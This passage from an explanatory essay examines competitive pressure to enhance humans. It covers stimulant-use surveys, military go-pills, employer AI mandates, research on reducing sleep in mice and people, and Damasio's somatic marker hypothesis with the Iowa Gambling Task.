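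His hardest case is an agent that wants growth for its own sake, which he calls a "locust". He contrasts it with an imaginary AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. That AI needs resources for its paperclips, so it has a reason to join a pact against waste. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would not want to copy the locust.

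Even so, the locust's advantage might be too small or too brief to matter. Colonists who wanted to create good lives could travel at full speed first and build their cities later. If carrying the plans for those cities slowed their probes by one part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model assumes short journeys, which give selection many generations of settlers to act on, and that long journeys would give it few. A locust that gained a lot of speed by burning everything it found would be a more serious rival, but nobody knows whether that is physically possible.

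Carlsmith admits that he chose locusts from all possible agents because they are so hard to compete with, and that real competition may never produce one. Among enhanced people, the nearest equivalent would be someone who had removed every desire except to work and invest. A banker who first wants money for her family and later wants it for its own sake is less extreme and easier to imagine. The engineer could match either of them for twenty years by living the same way, and then restore her sleep and evenings. But her rivals would carry on, and her share would start to fall again once she spent time and money on other things.

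## Do people already feel pressed to enhance themselves?

Nobody can yet take the treatment that the engineer and her colleague are considering, but healthy people can get drugs that keep them awake or help them concentrate. The best known are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamines, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, which they prescribe for narcolepsy. Few people take them without a medical need, and in two experiments almost two in three German students rejected them even in a hypothetical case. People are slightly more willing to take the drugs when others do. Pressure is easier to find where someone has authority over the user, as an air force has over its pilots.

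### How many people take the drugs?

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a drug. *Leistungssteigernde Mittel im Alltag und im Arbeitsleben* (Milin, Ebel and Schäfer, 2026) reviews surveys of the substances people take to perform better in daily life and at work. The table gives some of its figures for use in the past year and an Australian figure from *Non-Medical Use of Prescription Stimulants in Australia* (Johnson, Chan and colleagues, 2026).

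| Who answered | What counted | Used in past year |
|---|---|---|
| 21,663 Australians aged 14 and over | Prescription stimulants, for any non-medical reason | 1.8% |
| About 102,000 US adults | Prescription stimulants, including for weight loss | 2.1% |
| 1,128 German adults | Prescription stimulants | 2.2% |
| 11,197 German employees | Prescription stimulants, antidepressants, dementia drugs and beta blockers | 2.6% |
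| 3,984 students in Mainz, Germany | Prescription stimulants, cannabis, ecstasy and other illegal stimulants | 10.4% |
| 22,101 German adults | Anything taken to perform better, including coffee and supplements | 69.9% |

About one adult in fifty takes prescription stimulants without a medical need in a given year. The Mainz figure is higher partly because it includes cannabis and ecstasy, and only 13.9 per cent of the students invited to that survey replied. British studies asked about use at any time in a student's life. *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as "study drugs" by UK university students* pools them and finds that 345 of 4,997 students, or 6.9 per cent, had tried such a drug. Modafinil was the most common, taken by 9.9 per cent of students in the five studies that asked about each drug separately. Use may have risen over the years, but the trend was weak enough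 to be due to chance.

Some people who take drugs to improve their performance will not admit it. Researchers can get round this by using chance, such as the roll of a die, to decide which people must give a fixed answer, so that no single reply reveals whether someone is a user. *Using Caffeine Pills for Performance Enhancement* (Brand and Koch, 2016) reports that estimates for German students from this method range from 4 to 20 per cent, with the highest coming from a study that counted caffeine pills. Informal polls can overstate use. In one, a fifth of the *Nature* readers who responded said they had used a prescription drug to improve their performance, compared with 1 per cent of a large sample of German university teachers and professors.

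These figures do not show how many users felt pressed. The Australian survey did not record why people took stimulants, and many of those who took them also took cocaine, ecstasy or cannabis, so some of the use was probably recreational. Studies of motives find some fear of competition. Brand and Koch list fear of being at a disadvantage without the drugs among German students' main reasons for taking them. But most students in other interviews said they wanted to maintain their performance, not raise it. Milin and colleagues find much the same at work, where people take something to get through a night shift, a deadline or a day of back pain. An employee who takes a pill because she has too much to do is under pressure, but that pressure may have little to do with what her colleagues take.

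### Does other people's use make anyone more willing?

Experiments can test this more directly. In *Impact of Contextual Factors and Substance Characteristics on Perspectives toward Cognitive Enhancement*, Sattler, Forlini and colleagues (2013) asked 1,742 German students to imagine a student with an important exam coming up who learns of a substance that improves academic performance. The researchers randomly varied the details each participant read, including the side effects, the university's rules and whether none, half or all of the fellow students used the substance. Participants rated their willingness to take it in that student's place from 0 ("under no circumstances") to 9 ("in every case"). Willingness was highest when all the fellow students used the substance and lowest when none did. But 62.7 per cent of participants chose 0, and only 1.5 per cent chose 9.

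In a second experiment, reported in *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs* (2014), Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues asked 2,877 students a similar question. This time 65.3 per cent firmly refused the drug. Participants were 32 per cent more willing when all of the imaginary student's friends and acquaintances used the drug than when none did. Promising that the drug would triple the amount she could memorise, rather than increase it by 5 per cent, raised willingness by about as much. But the average answer was only 1.08 out of 9, so a rise of 32 per cent is about a third of a point.

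It is also unclear whether rivalry caused the rise. A student may worry about falling behind if everyone she knows takes a drug, but she may also conclude that it is safe, or that nobody will think badly of her. The engineer in the payoff table gained one point from the treatment whether or not her colleague took it, so other people's use need not change the advantage of taking it. Approval clearly mattered in the second experiment, where very strong criticism from people around the student cut willingness by 29 per cent, though suggestions from others that she try the drug had no measurable effect. In an earlier survey that Sattler and colleagues cite, only 7.5 per cent of respondents said they would take stimulants to improve their thinking if their friends did, and 5.7 per cent if an employer recommended it.

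Brand and Koch gave some of their 231 student participants false figures for how many German students used caffeine pills to help them learn. They told one group more than half and another 5 per cent, and gave the rest no figure. The best estimate at the time was about 10 per cent. The false figures made the link between students' attitudes to such aids and their willingness to try one 40 to 45 per cent weaker. They did not simply draw students towards the pills, and Brand and Koch think that news about peers might even put some people off.

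*Doping in chess* reports that players' drug tests have come back negative, even though chess should encourage rivalry, since one player can win only if the other loses. But players who know they may be tested have a good reason not to take drugs.

People who refuse one drug may still accept other enhancements. In some versions of the stories, the imaginary drugs could cause psychosis, a heart attack or severe depression. The 2013 researchers' model predicted a willingness of 3.60 for the most attractive combination of details, in which a struggling student's university had no rule against an over-the-counter substance with rare, mild side effects, and all the other students took it. It predicted 0.35 for the least attractive combination. *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace* cites a survey in which more than 90 per cent of Swiss students were prepared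 to try new products that raise IQ. Today's refusals would be a poor guide to how people would respond to a safe and effective treatment for sleep.

The two German experiments had different results on who is most willing to enhance. In the first, participants were more willing when the imaginary student was in the bottom 5 per cent of her year than when she was average or near the top, which suggests a wish to catch up. In the second, participants' opinions of their own academic skills made no measurable difference, but those with more exam anxiety were more willing.

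### Do the drugs work?

A drug that doesn't improve performance gives its users no competitive advantage, however many people take it. The evidence that existing drugs help healthy people is weak. Sattler and colleagues describe the gains as small to moderate, and Milin and colleagues call the benefit limited and dependent on the situation. Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026) conclude in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* that most methods of improving healthy adults' thinking, including drugs and brain training, have little or no effect.

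Most drug trials use simple tests of memory or reaction time, which may be a poor guide to how well someone does a day's work. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used a harder task, the knapsack problem, in which a person has to fill a bag with the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £9, and two others weigh 5 kilograms each and are worth £7 each. The first item has the most value per kilogram, but packing it leaves no room for either of the others, so the total is £9. Packing the other two instead gives £14. The number of combinations grows very quickly as items are added, so trying them at random is a poor method. Planning a delivery route or deciding how to repair a product can be hard in the same way.

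Forty volunteers aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. At each visit they took a single dose of a different treatment (methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo), and neither they nor the researchers knew which. They then attempted each of eight knapsack problems twice.

The drugs made people try harder. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem on methylphenidate than on the placebo, and about 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine. They also moved six or seven more items in and out of the bag. Modafinil also increased time and moves, but these effects were small enough that they could be due to chance. Participants found the best solution about half the time, with no significant change on the drugs, but the bags they packed were worth slightly less on average. Each move added less value on all three drugs. Their first full bag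 also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were choosing items less systematically.

Participants who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker ones tended to rise above it. If this result holds up, the drugs would probably harm the performance of people who are already best at difficult work. But the trial gave 40 people single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe, so it is weak evidence about regular users on lower doses. The trial also didn't test people who had gone without sleep, which is when many workers would want a stimulant.

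A drug like this could still spread through an office. A manager who saw the engineer working longer and more intently might promote her, even if her code got no better, and her colleagues would then start taking the drug too. People can also take a drug because they wrongly believe it works. In either case, they could all have the side effects and expense but produce no more than before.

### Commanders and employers

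Armed forces have handed out stimulants on a large scale. In the Second World War, German, British and American forces all supplied them to tired soldiers or aircrew. During the war in Afghanistan, US Air Force pilots could take dextroamphetamine, one of the drugs in the knapsack trial, to stay alert on long missions. The pilots, who called the tablets "go pills", signed a consent form which stated that taking the drug was voluntary and that nobody could punish a pilot for refusing. The form also stated that a commander might find a pilot unfit to fly a mission if he refused the drug when it seemed necessary.

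On the night of 17 April 2002, two American F-16 pilots who had taken go pills saw gunfire from Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar, where Canadian soldiers were training. One pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, believed he was under attack and dropped a bomb that killed four of the soldiers and wounded eight. Defence lawyers argued that the air force had pressed the pilots to take the drug and that it might have impaired their judgement. The air force rejected this explanation and reprimanded Schmidt for dereliction of duty in 2004. The case doesn't show whether the drug contributed, because an exhausted pilot might have made the same mistake without it. The consent form is better evidence of pressure, since it shows how an organisation can call a drug voluntary and still penalise people who refuse it.

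Civilian employers rarely ask employees to take stimulants, but some now require them to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff that he expected all of them to use it. Performance reviews would cover their use of it, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work. In August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who missed the deadline without a good reason. Meta told employees that what they achieved with AI would count in their 2026 performance reviews.

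Employers' orders to use AI tools show how quickly a new aid can become a condition of keeping a job, although using the tools isn't enhancement and engineers who comply keep all their traits. Coinbase gave its engineers a matter of days to comply, and it did not need to wait for proof that everyone who used the tools worked better. We can't determine from executives' statements how common such orders are, or how many workers would have used AI anyway.

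### Implants, and changes that last

Many Americans expect brain implants to bring similar pressure. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports views on a chip that would let healthy people process information more quickly and accurately. Pew surveyed 10,260 people in November 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. Six in ten thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if use became widespread, and 38 per cent thought they would not. Yet 78 per cent would not want one themselves, so at least 38 per cent of the sample must have both expected this pressure and not wanted a chip.

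In the Pew Research Center survey, 62 per cent of respondents expected the chips to make people more productive at work, but only 24 per cent expected them to lead to better decisions. Pew asked about "most people" in a future where chips were already common, so the answers are forecasts about others. People who predict pressure might resist it themselves.

*Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies* (Frascaria, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reports Swiss surveys of 1,000 people in 2023 and another 1,078 in 2025 about implants, brain-computer interfaces and wearable devices that extend human abilities. Participants rated seven risks from 1 to 5. The average rating for the risk of social or institutional pressure to adopt the devices stayed at about 3.8, while the ratings for the other six risks fell, though one fall was too small to mean much. Pressure therefore moved from fifth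 to third in the ranking. The share of people who said they used such a device rose from 5.1 to 8.9 per cent, but some respondents had counted pacemakers, so the true figures are probably lower.

Interest varies with the device and with who runs the survey. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) describes a YouGov poll in which 20 per cent of respondents across 17 countries and territories would consider a brain chip. *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices for Sleep, Focus or Mood* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reports on a survey of 500 American consumers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The devices in that survey stay outside the head and only read signals, so the greater interest is not surprising. Grinschgl and colleagues likewise found, in two laboratory studies with about 200 people each, that participants were much more willing to train their minds than to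 take drugs or have implants.

People also care about being able to change their minds. In Pew's survey, 59 per cent said that brain chips would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off. Today's drugs and AI tools already largely meet that condition. A student can take modafinil before one exam and never take it again, and the engineer can close her AI assistant when she goes home. Nobody in these studies had to choose whether to give up sleep or fear for good. Some people who take a pill might refuse a change because it is permanent, while others might accept it because they would no longer have to decide before every exam.

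Selection could make a trait rare even if most people refused to give it up, because it needs only a small minority to start from. The 1.5 per cent of students who chose "in every case" in the 2013 experiment may not be such a minority, because they were only imagining taking a substance before an exam. Someone willing to do that might still not want to give up sleep for the rest of her life.

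## Can the need for sleep be reduced or removed?

If a person who sleeps eight hours a night needed only four, she would be awake for twenty hours a day instead of sixteen, or 25 per cent longer. Over fifty years she would gain about 73,000 hours, equal to twelve and a half years of sixteen-hour days. *Total Wake* (Panchin and Kovalzon, 2021) points out that sleep takes up far more of a life than life extension would add under most optimistic forecasts.

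Free time would grow by much more than 25 per cent. If the engineer slept four hours less a night and worked none of the extra 28 waking hours a week, her time outside work and sleep would rise from 22 hours a week to 50.

People who already sleep less than eight hours have less to gain from cutting down. Someone who goes from seven hours to four has 18 per cent more waking time. A review in the journal *Brain Medicine*, reported by Columbia Gorge News, found that people in three hunter-gatherer societies without electric light sleep between 6.4 and 7.1 hours a night. UCLA Health's *Our ancestors probably didn't get 8 hours a night, either* describes sleep records from 94 adults in such societies, who stayed up an average of three hours and twenty minutes after sunset.

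### Why people get sleepy

Knowable Magazine's *The ones who need little sleep* describes the researcher Alexander Borbély's 1982 model, in which two processes control when people sleep. One is the body's daily clock, which responds to light and darkness. The other is sleep pressure, a need for sleep that builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep, much as hunger builds between meals.

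Researchers can estimate sleep pressure by recording the brain's electrical activity. Sleep alternates between rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when brain waves are fast, and non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep and its slow waves. The longer an animal has been awake, the stronger the slow waves when it next sleeps.

Orexin, a chemical messenger from a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus, helps keep people awake. Emmanuel Mignot and Masashi Yanagisawa won a Lasker award in 2026 for their work on it (Saper, 2026, *Mignot and Yanagisawa win Lasker prize*). They showed that a lack of orexin signalling causes type 1 narcolepsy, in which people struggle to stay awake during the day and can suddenly lose control of their muscles.

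Scientists suspect that sleep restores energy, clears waste from the brain, prunes connections between neurons and strengthens memories. But the neurologist Louis Ptáček told Knowable Magazine that "we don't understand what sleep is, let alone what it's for".

Panchin and Kovalzon set out two theories of why animals sleep. The more widely held one is that sleep does some vital job that the body can't do while awake. The other, whose strongest advocate is the sleep researcher Jerome Siegel, is that inactivity is itself the benefit, because an animal that stays awake for longer is more exposed to danger in the wild. If sleep does a vital job, anyone who wants to shorten it has to find out what the job is and get it done some other way. If Siegel is right, turning down the urge to sleep might be enough. Sleep would then be an example of what Bostrom calls evolutionary disequilibrium, a habit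 that suited life among predators but is of little use to people who are safe indoors.

### People who need less

Natural short sleepers regularly sleep about four to six hours a night and show no sign of sleep loss. Researchers have found mutations linked to the trait in only about 50 families, according to National Geographic's *Why Some People Don't Need as Much Sleep to Feel Refreshed* (2026). Brad Johnson, a 70-year-old from Utah who belongs to one of these families, feels sharp after five hours. He sleeps no more than six, even after a 24-hour journey to Europe.

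Many more people believe they are like him than actually are. The geneticist Ying-Hui Fu, who has studied these families with Ptáček for decades, often meets people who get by on little sleep only with the help of alarms and caffeine. They may not notice the effects, because people are bad at judging their own tiredness. The sleep researcher Jamie Zeitzer says in Scientific American's *Why Do Some People Need Less Sleep?* that people who sleep longer at weekends or on holiday probably need more sleep than they usually get.

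Fu and Ptáček look for a rare mutation shared by the short sleepers in a family, then give the same mutation to mice. They and others have linked the trait to at least five genes. Chen, Xing and colleagues found the fifth, SIK3, by studying a 70-year-old woman (*The SIK3-N783Y mutation is associated with the human natural short sleep trait*, 2025). She reported sleeping three hours a night, but recordings of her activity showed an average of 6.3 (Tom's Guide, *People with this gene can thrive on just 4 hours of sleep*). Mice with her mutation slept about 31 minutes less a day than other mice (FOX 26 Houston, *Rare genetic mutation allows some people to thrive on 4 hours*). A treatment that cut the engineer's sleep by 31 minutes a day would add only 3 per cent to her waking time.

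These studies all started with people who slept unusually little. In *The impact of Mendelian sleep and circadian genetic variants*, Weedon, Jones and colleagues (2022) instead searched the DNA of 191,929 people, most of them volunteers in a British health study called UK Biobank, for mutations that earlier researchers had reported. They then checked how long the carriers slept. People without the mutations reported sleeping an average of 7.2 hours. The table compares the UK Biobank carriers with the original families.

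| Gene | Original short sleepers | Mice with the mutation | UK Biobank carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC2 | Two people in one family, 6.25 hours on average | Slept less | 10 people, 7.3 hours |
| ADRB1 | Six people in one family, 4 to 6 hours | Slept 55 minutes less | 69 people, 7.1 hours |
| NPSR1 | A father and son, 5.5 and 4.3 hours | Slept 71 minutes less | None found |
| GRM1 | Two families with different mutations | Slept less | 67 people, 7.1 hours; 3 people, 8 hours |
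| SIK3 | One woman, 6.3 hours | Slept 31 minutes less | Not tested |

Carriers of the ADRB1 mutation were no more likely than anyone else to sleep six hours or less. Fifteen of them wore activity monitors, and even the shortest sleeper averaged 6 hours 53 minutes. The monitors could detect large genetic effects, as they showed that people with a damaged copy of another gene, PER2, slept almost an hour earlier than others.

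This makes it doubtful that one mutation alone can halve a person's need for sleep. The original families may also have had many other variants that shorten sleep, each with a small effect. Weedon and colleagues add that genetic background, daylight or social habits might explain the difference, and that their data can't show whether the mutations cause short sleep in the families where researchers first found them. The DEC2 result is particularly weak because it is based on ten people. Natural short sleepers like Johnson may well exist, but copying one of their mutations into a patient might not shorten the patient's sleep.

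It is also unclear what short sleepers do differently. Fu thinks they sleep more efficiently, so their bodies finish in four or six hours what takes other people eight. Phyllis Zee, who directs a sleep centre, suggests they might have more deep sleep or clear waste faster. Short sleepers have a reputation for energy and optimism, but the father and son in the NPSR1 study contacted Fu's team themselves, and people who volunteer may be livelier than those who don't.

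Mice with the father and son's mutation avoided the memory problems that usually follow short sleep. Siegel accepts that the gene helps to regulate sleep, but he sees no evidence that needing less sleep improves memory or thinking. He points out that people also consolidate memories while awake, and even under anaesthetic. If he is right, short sleepers are less remarkable, but memory is also a weaker reason to think that everyone else needs a full night.

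### Mice that stopped getting sleepy

In *Wake-activated neuronal populations that regulate sleep drive* (2026), Joo, Diester and colleagues in Basel and at Harvard tried to reduce sleep in mice. They first looked for the cells that make mice sleepy. They kept mice awake for six hours of the day, when mice normally sleep, by putting new objects in their cages or misting them with water so that they groomed themselves. They then stained the animals' brains for a protein that marks recently active neurons. Activity rose with time awake and fell during recovery in several places, and the team chose two for further tests: the median raphe in the brainstem and a small area near the front of the hypothalamus.

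Cells that become more active during a long day might make the animal sleepy or help it stay awake. To find out which, the researchers gave the cells a receptor that let a drug switch them on. They gave mice the drug at nightfall, when mice are rested and active, and over the next three hours the animals slept two to three times as much as usual, and more deeply. When the researchers instead made the cells less active, mice slept less and tried to fall asleep less often while being kept awake.

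Joo and colleagues then tried to reduce sleep for weeks at a time. They used a virus to add a potassium channel to two types of neuron in the median raphe, which made both harder to activate. Non-REM sleep fell by nearly 70 per cent compared with mice that received a harmless virus. The treated mice stayed awake over six and a half hours longer each day, and their average stretch of wakefulness was more than twice as long.

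When the researchers kept the treated mice awake for another six hours, the mice made no attempt to sleep and did not significantly catch up afterwards, even though animals that had already lost this much sleep should have had a strong need for more. Their slow waves were also weaker than those of normal mice, when so much time awake should have made them stronger.

About 17 per cent of the treated mice died, probably because they lost even more sleep than the others. The survivors moved around more than normal mice and gnawed more wood from the blocks in their cages, but they were not significantly more anxious. To test memory, the researchers gave each mouse five brief foot shocks in a box and later returned it there to see whether it froze in fear. After one day, treated mice froze somewhat less than normal ones, perhaps because they were more restless. After 14 days there was little difference.

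Joo and colleagues suggest that sleep pressure built up more slowly in the mice, so they were not short of sleep. Natural short sleepers, by contrast, have stronger slow waves than usual, as if they were under more sleep pressure but could tolerate it.

The mice might instead have still needed sleep but stopped noticing the need. The deaths support this explanation, though the survivors' good memory counts against it. The experiment can't settle the matter because it lasted only weeks and tested only one simple kind of memory in the surviving mice. Öz (2026) notes in *Scientists May Have Found The Brain's Hidden Sleep Switch* that the experiment doesn't show that everything sleep does was still intact, or that people could safely do the same.

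The treatment killed one patient in six, so no doctor could offer it to healthy people. It also did not remove sleep completely, since the survivors kept about 30 per cent of their non-REM sleep.

In another study, Kort Driessen and colleagues (2026) tried to give awake mice the benefits of sleep (NIH, *Researchers trigger sleep's restorative effect in parts of the awake brain*). They made neurons that control movement and touch switch on and off together, as neurons do in deep sleep. de Chassey (2026) reports in *Making waves* that the treated side of the brain then needed less recovery sleep and that memory improved.

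A device that could do this across the whole human brain might do some of the work of sleep, even if that work is vital. But neurons that keep switching off probably work less well. Panchin and Kovalzon note that thinking suffers when small parts of a tired brain fall asleep on their own. A worker who let parts of her brain sleep in turn would stay awake longer, but perhaps not at full ability.

### A drug that replaces a missing signal

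On 5 August 2026 the drug company Takeda announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved oveporexton, sold as Orzeyful, for adults with type 1 narcolepsy. The tablets activate one of the receptors that orexin normally acts on. The approval was based on two 12-week trials with 273 participants, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's notice *FDA approves Orzeyful for narcolepsy type 1 in adults*. Patients were randomly assigned the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor the researchers knew who had received which. *FDA Approves Oveporexton for Narcolepsy Type 1* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that patients on the drug stayed awake better during the day and had fewer sudden losses of muscle control.

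The trials give little evidence that the drug would help healthy people sleep less, even though short sleepers with the DEC2 mutation seem to produce extra orexin. *Orexin-2 Receptor Agonists in Narcolepsy* explains that most people with type 1 narcolepsy have lost a large share of their orexin neurons. The drug therefore replaces a signal that healthy people already have. The trials tested whether patients could stay awake by day, not whether they could do without sleep at night. The patients' nights also became less broken, so some of the benefit may have come from better sleep.

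The side effects are another reason for doubt. ChemXplore's *Takeda's ORZEYFUL (oveporexton) approved by FDA for narcolepsy type 1* reports insomnia in 60 per cent of patients on the higher dose and 55 per cent on the lower one, compared with 1 per cent on the placebo. Someone with insomnia has trouble sleeping but still needs to sleep. If the drug kept a healthy engineer awake until three in the morning, she could use the extra hours that night but might be tired the next afternoon.

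Animal experiments also suggest that making the brain more alert does not reduce the need for sleep. Joo and colleagues list several ways to keep rodents highly alert, including giving them cocaine or methamphetamine and stimulating cells in the part of the brain that produces orexin. In every case the animals later slept longer or more deeply. The stimulants that soldiers and students take may likewise only postpone sleep.

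### Should anyone develop a treatment?

A treatment that safely reduced the need for sleep would help many people who don't want to work longer. Nearly one in three American adults report getting less than seven hours of sleep. Night-shift nurses and parents of new babies can't always sleep when they need to, and such a treatment could protect their health. It might also help against disease. Dong, Ptáček and Fu (2023), in *Mutant β1-adrenergic receptor improves REM sleep and ameliorates tau accumulation*, found that a short-sleep mutation reduced the build-up of tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, in mice prone to that build-up.

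Some unusual patients seem to show that people can live with very little sleep, but one such case, reported by the French sleep scientist Michel Jouvet and retold by Panchin and Kovalzon, is too unusual to rely on. In Jouvet's account, a patient with Morvan's disease, a rare disorder that can cause severe insomnia, went four months without sleep while doctors recorded his brain activity. He read newspapers, won at cards and had no trouble with attention or memory, though he hallucinated for a few minutes each night. Only about 20 cases of sleep loss in this disease are on record, and none of the others matches Jouvet's description.

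The evidence on REM sleep is stronger because it comes from more people. One man had only six minutes of it a night after shrapnel damaged his brain, and he became a lawyer and a painter. Many antidepressants also suppress REM sleep, and some patients have gone without it for years with no noticeable harm to their thinking.

Rats died when researchers kept them awake for long enough, but pigeons survived the same method. Sandpipers sleep less while migrating, and frigate birds sleep less while raising young, both apparently without harm.

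Selection can greatly reduce sleep, at least in fruit flies. Over 13 generations, researchers bred one group that slept about three hours a day and another that slept almost 18, and the short sleepers lived just as long. Other short-sleeping flies have died young, including a mutant that slept about a third as much as normal flies. Because the researchers chose which flies bred, the breeding experiment doesn't show that short sleepers would win if the flies had to compete for food or mates.

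The main objection to a treatment is that it might stop a process nobody yet knows about. During deep sleep, slow waves of neural activity widen blood vessels and help fluid move through the brain, which may wash out waste. A person with a treated brain would still have tissue to clean, unlike an upload. Even if Siegel is right that sleep began as a way of avoiding danger, removing it could be harmful because the body may have since come to rely on it for other functions.

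Some harms might take decades to appear. If the treatment led to dementia at 65, taking it could still give the engineer a competitive advantage for most of her career. She could win every promotion before she fell ill, and by then her colleagues might have taken it too.

Long-term studies of natural short sleepers could help to settle whether people can safely sleep less. Dong and colleagues say that people with the trait rarely suffer from diseases of old age, but few families with it are known, and healthy people may be more likely to volunteer for research. Even a large study would show only that short sleep is safe for people born with the trait, and acquiring it at 30 might still be harmful.

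Zeitzer also worries that even if such a drug had no serious side effects, some people might come under pressure to take it so they could work more hours. He says they would still need time off, however little they slept.

### Would anyone miss it?

If sleep can be reduced at all, it is probably by an hour or two a night. *The new science of sleep* reports that short sleepers naturally need as little as 6 to 6.25 hours, and researchers have so far found no mental deficits in them. If the engineer could safely sleep six hours instead of eight, she would gain 12.5 per cent more waking time, half of what she would gain by sleeping four. The reports of people who thrive on four hours are based on few cases, and the woman with the SIK3 mutation slept twice as long as she thought. No experiment has safely removed the need for sleep.

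Whether she would lose anything she values depends partly on which kind of sleep she gave up. People experience little or nothing in the deepest sleep, so few would want it for its own sake if something else served the same functions. REM sleep seems easier to do without, but people have most of their vivid dreams during it. Mice with the NPSR1 mutation lost mainly non-REM sleep, while mice with the ADRB1 mutation lost both kinds. Someone who loved her dreams would have a good reason to prefer a treatment based on NPSR1, even if it saved no more time.

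She might lose smaller pleasures too. Live Science's *Rare genetic mutation lets some people thrive on just 4 hours* reports that natural short sleepers tend to feel worse if they sleep longer than usual, so a treated person might no longer enjoy a lie-in. One member of a couple could also be wide awake at four every morning while the other slept until seven.

Many people would accept these losses for two more waking hours a day. The extra 14 hours a week would let the engineer join a choir and see her friends, and her life would probably be better even if she sometimes missed sleeping late. The trade would be much worse if her employer got the hours, because she could then be working 104 hours a week instead of 90 and still have only 22 to herself.

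## Is emotion a cost, or part of how people decide?

Emotions affect the work itself, unlike sleep, which takes time away from it. An engineer who dreads a review may put off a difficult task, and she can lose a month's output to grief. If she felt nothing about outcomes, she would avoid those losses, but she would need some other way to decide what to do. Studies of people with brain injuries suggest that people decide poorly when they have to rely on intelligence alone.

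An edit could change any of three things that people call emotion. Suppose the engineer is about to release some code and hesitates. A signal in her brain marks "release now" as worse than "test again", her heart beats faster and her palms sweat, and she feels uneasy. One of these can change without another, as when a violinist takes a beta blocker before a concert and her hands stop shaking, though she still feels nervous. An employer has most reason to care about the signal, because it affects what the engineer does, but the engineer has most reason to care about the feeling if she fears becoming one of Bostrom's efficient minds that feel nothing.

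### Patients who could reason but chose badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) reports that they still had normal IQs, memory, language and logic. Yet people who had once been successful now struggled to plan a working day. They chose unsuitable friends and activities, and often lost money, social standing and the trust of their families. They also showed and felt little emotion in situations that would once have moved them.

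Damasio proposed that the missing emotion explained the bad decisions. When something turns out well or badly, the brain stores a link between that kind of situation and the emotion that came with it. When a similar situation arises, the link brings back a trace of the bodily state that accompanied the emotion, which marks an option as good or bad. He called this trace a somatic marker, from the Greek word for body. Markers let people reject most options quickly and think carefully about the few that remain. Without them, he wrote, options become "virtually equalized", and a person has to compare every option by logic, which is slow and can leave out what past experience taught.

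In Damasio's hypothesis, a somatic marker can involve actual changes in the heart and gut, but the brain can also represent those changes without producing them, through what he calls the "as if" loop. A marker can influence a choice even when the person doesn't notice it. The hypothesis therefore gives the engineer a strong reason to keep the signal, but a weaker one to keep her racing heart or the feeling of unease.

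The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* gives the body an even smaller part. It calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotion "rather overwhelming", and criticises the hypothesis for involving the body in decisions at all. If this is right, removing the bodily reaction might do little harm to judgement, but removing the brain's evaluation of good and bad outcomes could still harm it.

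### Four decks of cards

Standard laboratory tests did not pick up the patients' problem, so the Iowa researchers designed a card game that did. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) describe it in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. A player receives $2,000 in play money and chooses cards one at a time from four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. The player does not know how the decks differ or that the game will end after 100 cards. The table combines their figures with the card-by-card schedule in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

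| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of about $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept going back to A and B. The researchers also measured the players' skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Both groups reacted after they won or lost. Healthy players also began to react in the five seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, but the patients did not.

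The group's best-known experiment was *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). The researchers stopped the game every so often to ask players what they knew about it. Before healthy players could say which decks were bad, they seemed to sweat when about to choose from those decks and to start avoiding them. Several patients eventually worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them.

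In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Maia and McClelland suspected that players had known more than they said. The original researchers had asked only open questions, such as "Tell me how you feel about this game." Maia and McClelland put these questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, on which they rated each deck and estimated what it would win or lose. Nearly all the students in the second group who were choosing well could say which decks were better, and most gave figures that justified their choice. More students knew the best strategy than followed it. Unconscious markers could still have played a part, but they were no longer needed to explain the results.

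Maia and McClelland also suggested that difficulty dropping a habit that used to pay could explain the patients' choices, whatever they felt. The bad decks look good at first, because deck B pays $100 a card for some time before its first loss. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, similar patients did about as well as healthy players. The sweating, too, may have been a reaction to the size of the stakes, since players sweated more before choosing from the good decks in a version where those decks had the larger swings.

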